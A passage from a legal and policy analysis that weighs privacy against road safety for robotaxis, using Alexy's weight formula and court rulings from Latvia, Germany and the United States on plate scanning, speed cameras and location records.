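Iₚ is how seriously the measure interferes with privacy, and Iₛ is how seriously safety would suffer without it. Wₚ and Wₛ are the abstract weights of the two values, or their importance apart from the case at hand. For example, Alexy thinks the right to life has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Rₚ and Rₛ are the reliability of the evidence on each side.

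Interferences and abstract weights score 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Evidence scores 1 if it is reliable, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. Privacy takes priority if W is above 1, and safety does if it is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the legislature may choose between them.

Alexy's simplest example is a German law that made tobacco companies print health warnings. The Constitutional Court treated this as a light interference with their business, and the health reasons were serious, so the fraction is 1/4 and the warnings stand.

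Iₛ covers only what would be lost without the measure in question, so the formula counts the safety a data practice adds, not the benefit of automated driving as a whole. This creates a large difference between two decisions about robotaxis.

Suppose first that a government is deciding whether to allow the cars at all, with live cameras but nearly all images deleted within seconds. We might rate the interference with privacy as light (1), privacy's abstract weight as moderate (2) and the evidence for the interference as reliable (1), which gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Without the cars, many people would die who could have lived, so the loss of safety is serious (4). Life also has the highest abstract weight (4). Waymo's record is convincing on injuries but still too short to be convincing on deaths, so the evidence is plausible (½). The safety side is 4 × 4 × ½ = 8, so W is 2/8 = ¼ and the government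 should allow the cars.

Now suppose the company wants to keep all its street video, unblurred, indefinitely. This would seriously interfere with privacy, so the privacy side is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. The cars would drive almost as safely without the archive, so the loss of safety is light and the safety side is 1 × 4 × ½ = 2. W is 8 / 2 = 4, so the company should not keep the video.

Other people would choose other ratings, and the table shows how much depends on them.

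| Decision | Privacy side | Safety side | W | Which side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the cars | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | ¼ | Safety |
| Allow the cars, with live filming rated serious | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 1 | Neither |
| Keep all video | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 | 4 | Privacy |
| Keep all video, with the lost safety rated serious | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 4 × ½ = 8 | 1 | Neither |
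| Keep all video, with the intrusion rated light | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 | 1 | Neither |
| Keep all video, with the intrusion rated light and the evidence for it plausible | 1 × 2 × ½ = 1 | 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 | ½ | Safety |

The case for allowing the cars holds up fairly well, since rating live filming as a serious interference produces only a tie. The case against keeping the video depends much more on the ratings. An advocate who accepts the break-even analysis's generous figure of 183 lives saved a year by the archive could reasonably call the loss of those lives serious.

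The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thinks the weighing comes down to subjective decisions. On their view, the numbers only make a judgment that the judge has already made look objective.

Alexy concedes that the formula's real premises are "not numbers but judgments", but he argues that these judgments aren't arbitrary, because courts give reasons for them that other people can examine. Almost everyone would agree, for example, that a health warning burdens a tobacco company less than a ban on tobacco would. He also accepts that legal scales have to be crude, because nobody could justify a rating such as "seriously slightly moderate".

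That crudeness is a problem for road safety, because losing 183 lives a year and losing 18,320 both score 4. Alexy's finer nine-step scale, with values from 1 to 256, could separate them, but he gives no rule for turning a number of deaths into a step. The formula therefore leaves open whether small losses to many people add up. It can still help two people who disagree about the archive identify which rating they disagree on. If they disagree on Rₛ, for example, better evidence might settle the dispute.

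Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* examines a different objection, that some conflicting constitutional principles cannot be balanced because they are not comparable. Alexy answers that judges compare how much a life and a recording each matter under the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. This gives judges within one country a common standard, but judges in countries with different constitutions may reach different answers.

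### Publishing drivers' penalty points

In Latvia, anyone could ask the road-safety authority about a driver's penalty points without giving a reason, and businesses could obtain the data to republish. A driver with penalty points, known in the case as B, challenged the law, and Latvia's Constitutional Court put questions to the EU's highest court. The Latvian government argued that openness would let the public identify habitual offenders and encourage everyone to drive better, according to Courthouse News.

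In June 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Latvia in case C-439/19. It accepted that governments may process personal data to improve road safety, but held that Latvia had not shown that it needed to publish drivers' penalty points. According to the court's press release, *EU data protection law precludes Latvian legislation* (2021), Latvia had many less intrusive methods available, such as driving bans and compulsory training. The judges added that publication could stigmatise drivers, and that traffic offences serious enough to earn points count as criminal offences under the GDPR, which gives data about such offences extra protection.

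The judges did not estimate how many deaths publication might prevent. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-439/19 / Judgment* states that limits on privacy may apply "only in so far as is strictly necessary", and Latvia had to show that its law met this standard. A robotaxi company that wanted to release street video to anyone who asked would likewise have to show more than that roads are dangerous. The ruling is less useful as a guide to video that only the company's engineers see, because that intrusion is smaller and the link to safety is closer.

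### Scanning every number plate

In the Bavarian case, police used hidden devices to read the number plates of passing vehicles and check them against lists of wanted people and vehicles. The system immediately deleted any plate that was not on a list. A man who often drove between homes in Bavaria and Austria sued to keep his plates from being scanned. Germany's highest administrative court held that the scans did not interfere with his rights, since his plate was not on any list and would leave no trace.

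In December 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court disagreed and abandoned its view of ten years earlier. It held that the police interfere with the rights of everyone they scan, even if they delete the data immediately, because they want to check each driver. The judges thought people in a free society should be able to travel without having to prove to the state that they are law-abiding.

The judges concluded that the interference had considerable weight because the police secretly scanned the plates of huge numbers of people who had given no cause for suspicion. They reached this conclusion even though number plates are visible to everyone, the check takes seconds, and most drivers suffer no consequences. Police could therefore scan plates only to protect something of at least considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property. The judges struck down part of the Bavarian law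 and gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to repair other parts. They also ruled on similar laws in Baden-Württemberg and Hesse.

The judges saw no interference where a system picks up strangers' data incidentally, for purely technical reasons, and deletes them immediately, anonymously and without anyone seeking to learn them. That comes close to describing a robotaxi that detects a pedestrian, brakes and discards the image, but it does not cover a company that stores the image for later use.

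The judges also distinguished looking for wanted people from controlling a dangerous activity. Police generally need specific grounds to search for someone among passers-by. But drivers create a danger to others, so police may check them for road-safety reasons without suspecting anyone in particular, as in random traffic stops. This reasoning supports cameras that watch drivers more than cameras that watch pedestrians, who create little danger.

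### Average-speed cameras in Lower Saxony

The day after the judges reached that decision, and weeks before they published it, the state of Lower Saxony switched on Germany's first average-speed camera system. It covered 2,183 metres of a main road near Hannover with a limit of 100 km/h. *Verkehrsüberwachung durch Abschnittskontrolle* (2020), a report by the state's interior ministry (Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Inneres und Sport), explains how it worked. Cameras photographed the back of each vehicle at the start and end of the stretch, and the system turned each number plate into a code that could not be turned back into the plate. It matched the codes and calculated the vehicle's average speed from the distance and the time between the photographs. It photographed the driver from the front only if the vehicle had gone too fast, and deleted the data on everyone else.

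A man who used the road almost every day sued, and in March 2019 the administrative court in Hannover ordered the police to stop recording his plates. They switched the system off the same day. The Constitutional Court now treated every scan as an interference, so the police needed a specific law to allow it, but Lower Saxony was relying on a general police power. A higher court in Lüneburg rejected the police's appeal in May, according to *OVG Lüneburg weist Beschwerde zurück* (2019), a notice from the state's data-protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen.

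Two weeks later a new state law came into force. It allows police to record only the vehicle, its plate and direction, and the time and place. The pictures must not show drivers or passengers, signs must announce the cameras, and the system must immediately delete the data on anyone who kept to the limit. In November the Lüneburg court ruled for the police, who restarted the system the next day.

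The driver's later constitutional complaint, published by the civil-liberties group freiheitsfoo (2020), summarises the court's reasons. He had argued that ordinary speed cameras were less intrusive. The judges replied that such cameras were also less effective, because they slow traffic only at one point and make some drivers brake suddenly, and that a row of them would have needed far more staff and equipment. The judges also relied on the Constitutional Court's point about dangerous activities, and noted that this was a single pilot with no sign of spreading across the state. Germany's highest administrative court refused to hear an appeal in 2020, and the driver then turned to the Constitutional Court.

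Switching the system on and off produced unusually good evidence of its effect. Average speeds fell by 2 to 10 km/h while it was running and returned to their old level after the March ruling. The ministry estimates that the largest fall, from 105 to 95 km/h, corresponds to about 25% fewer deaths, but there were too few crashes to confirm this. Police recorded eight crashes in the eight months without the system and seven in the following year with it, five of which involved wild animals. Nobody was hurt in any of the crashes.

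Three people had died on that stretch in the three years before construction began. If the system prevented a quarter of such deaths, it would save one life about every four years. At roughly five million vehicles a year, that is about 20 million scans for each life saved. The true number is probably higher, because officials chose the road for its unusually bad record, and such roads tend to improve anyway. The Lüneburg judges did not make this calculation, but they accepted a small benefit because the law kept the loss of privacy very small.

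The system shut down permanently around the start of 2024, and some news reports blamed data protection. LfD Niedersachsen's *Statement zum Aus von „Section Control“* (2024) disputes this. Officials required stronger digital signatures to prove that nobody had tampered with the measurements, and the manufacturer chose not to upgrade. The commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, warned against setting road safety against data protection.

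### Early guidelines and German law on automated cars

The German ethics commission that wanted drivers to control their vehicle data published 20 rules in 2017, under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. It said governments should license automated cars only if the cars are likely to do less harm than human drivers, in which case introducing them may even be an ethical duty. But the commission found it ethically questionable to connect all vehicles and control them centrally if this could lead to total surveillance of road users. It also said that people can choose freely whether to share their data only if they have a serious alternative.

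An expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020. It wanted companies to stop requiring people to accept all data collection in order to use the car. It also asked companies to tell pedestrians, as well as passengers, what data the cars collect. The recommendations had no legal force, but German lawmakers were already deciding which data an automated car must store.

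Some cars can drive themselves but may hand control back to a driver. Since 2017, German law has required these cars to store the time and position of each handover, each request for the driver to take over and each technical fault. These data are meant to show whether the person or the system was driving. The car's keeper must normally delete them after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. Authorities that enforce traffic law can demand the data, and so can crash victims who need them to claim compensation.

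A 2021 German law requires the keepers of cars that need no driver to store 13 kinds of data during unusual events such as a crash, a near miss or an unplanned swerve. The data include position, speed, braking, software version and commands from remote staff. Germany's vehicle authority may use the data to supervise the cars and may pass non-personal data to researchers. Video of the street is not among the 13 kinds, so a company that wants to keep it has to justify doing so under the GDPR. The law ties storage to particular events and purposes, much as the EU's driver-monitoring rules tie a camera to its warning function.

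### Searches, warrants and American cars

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a company that films a public street. American judges therefore seldom ask whether a company's recording is necessary. Someone who sues in federal court over stored footage must also show the concrete harm that *TransUnion* requires.

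The Supreme Court has, however, weighed road safety against privacy at police checkpoints. In 1990 it upheld a Michigan checkpoint where officers stopped 126 vehicles for about 25 seconds each and arrested two drunk drivers. The majority thought the danger of drunk driving outweighed such a brief intrusion. Ten years later the Court struck down Indianapolis checkpoints where police looked for drugs, because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court's distinction resembles the German one between controlling a dangerous activity and searching for suspects.

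*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records that a company already held. FBI agents investigating a series of robberies obtained 127 days of location records, containing 12,898 points, from Timothy Carpenter's phone company. They used a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. Earlier cases had held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Court decided by five votes to four that this rule did not apply to the location records, because phones record their owners' movements automatically and are almost impossible to live without. Police now generally need a warrant for seven days or more of such records.

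A robotaxi rider's trip history reveals similar things, but prosecutors could argue that the rider chose to order each trip and could have travelled another way. That argument would weaken if robotaxis replaced most other cars. *Carpenter* applies less clearly to street video, because the majority said that its ruling did not call ordinary security cameras into question. But in 2021 a federal appeals court applied *Carpenter* to police planes that photographed most of Baltimore, since officers could use the stored images to follow people's movements over many days. Stored video from thousands of robotaxis might allow the same thing. A warrant requirement would still not limit how much video a robotaxi company keeps, or stop it from reporting passengers to the police, as Waymo did in San Mateo.

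California also requires automated cars to save their sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and companies to keep that data for three years. For data that the car does not need to drive safely, the company must either tell passengers what it collects and how it uses it, or make the data anonymous. A 2023 law restricts selling video from cameras inside new cars or using it for advertising, but lawmakers wrote it for people who buy or lease a car, so it does little for people who hail one. Californians can also ask companies to disclose or delete their personal information, but pedestrians will find this right hard to use because companies do not have to identify people in their video.

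Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. The state has also withdrawn permission over unsafe driving, from Cruise in 2023 and for Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. Its privacy rules mostly require companies to tell passengers about recordings rather than to record less.

Federal proposals have also concentrated on safety. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have made manufacturers write a privacy plan covering how they collect, share and store data on passengers, but it did not say how much they could keep. A 2026 House bill with the same name centres on a "safety case", a documented argument that a company's cars are safe enough. A 2015 federal law gives the data in a car's crash recorder to the car's owner or lessee, which for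 a robotaxi means the operating company, not the passenger.

### Single measures and whole technologies

Each of these courts ruled on a particular measure, not on whether cameras on the road are good or bad overall. The Latvian case was about publishing one kind of record, the Bavarian case about checking plates against police lists, and the Hannover case about one stretch of road. The government had to defend that measure in each case, so it could not rely on the total number of road deaths. Decisions about whole technologies have mostly been based on safety instead. The German commission's test for licensing automated cars compares the harm they cause with the harm human drivers cause, and California suspends permits for dangerous driving, but privacy plays little part in either.

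This division of labour suits robotaxis fairly well, because most of the privacy loss comes from practices that a government can restrict without stopping the cars. Its weakness is that measures that seem acceptable alone can together let someone follow a person everywhere. The German Constitutional Court addressed this problem in 2010, in a ruling on a law that made phone companies store records of everyone's calls. It held that lawmakers considering a new duty to store data must take account of all the data that others already hold. A regulator who applied that idea to robotaxis would judge a fleet's video archive together with other records of people's movements, and might set stricter limits as each new fleet arrived.
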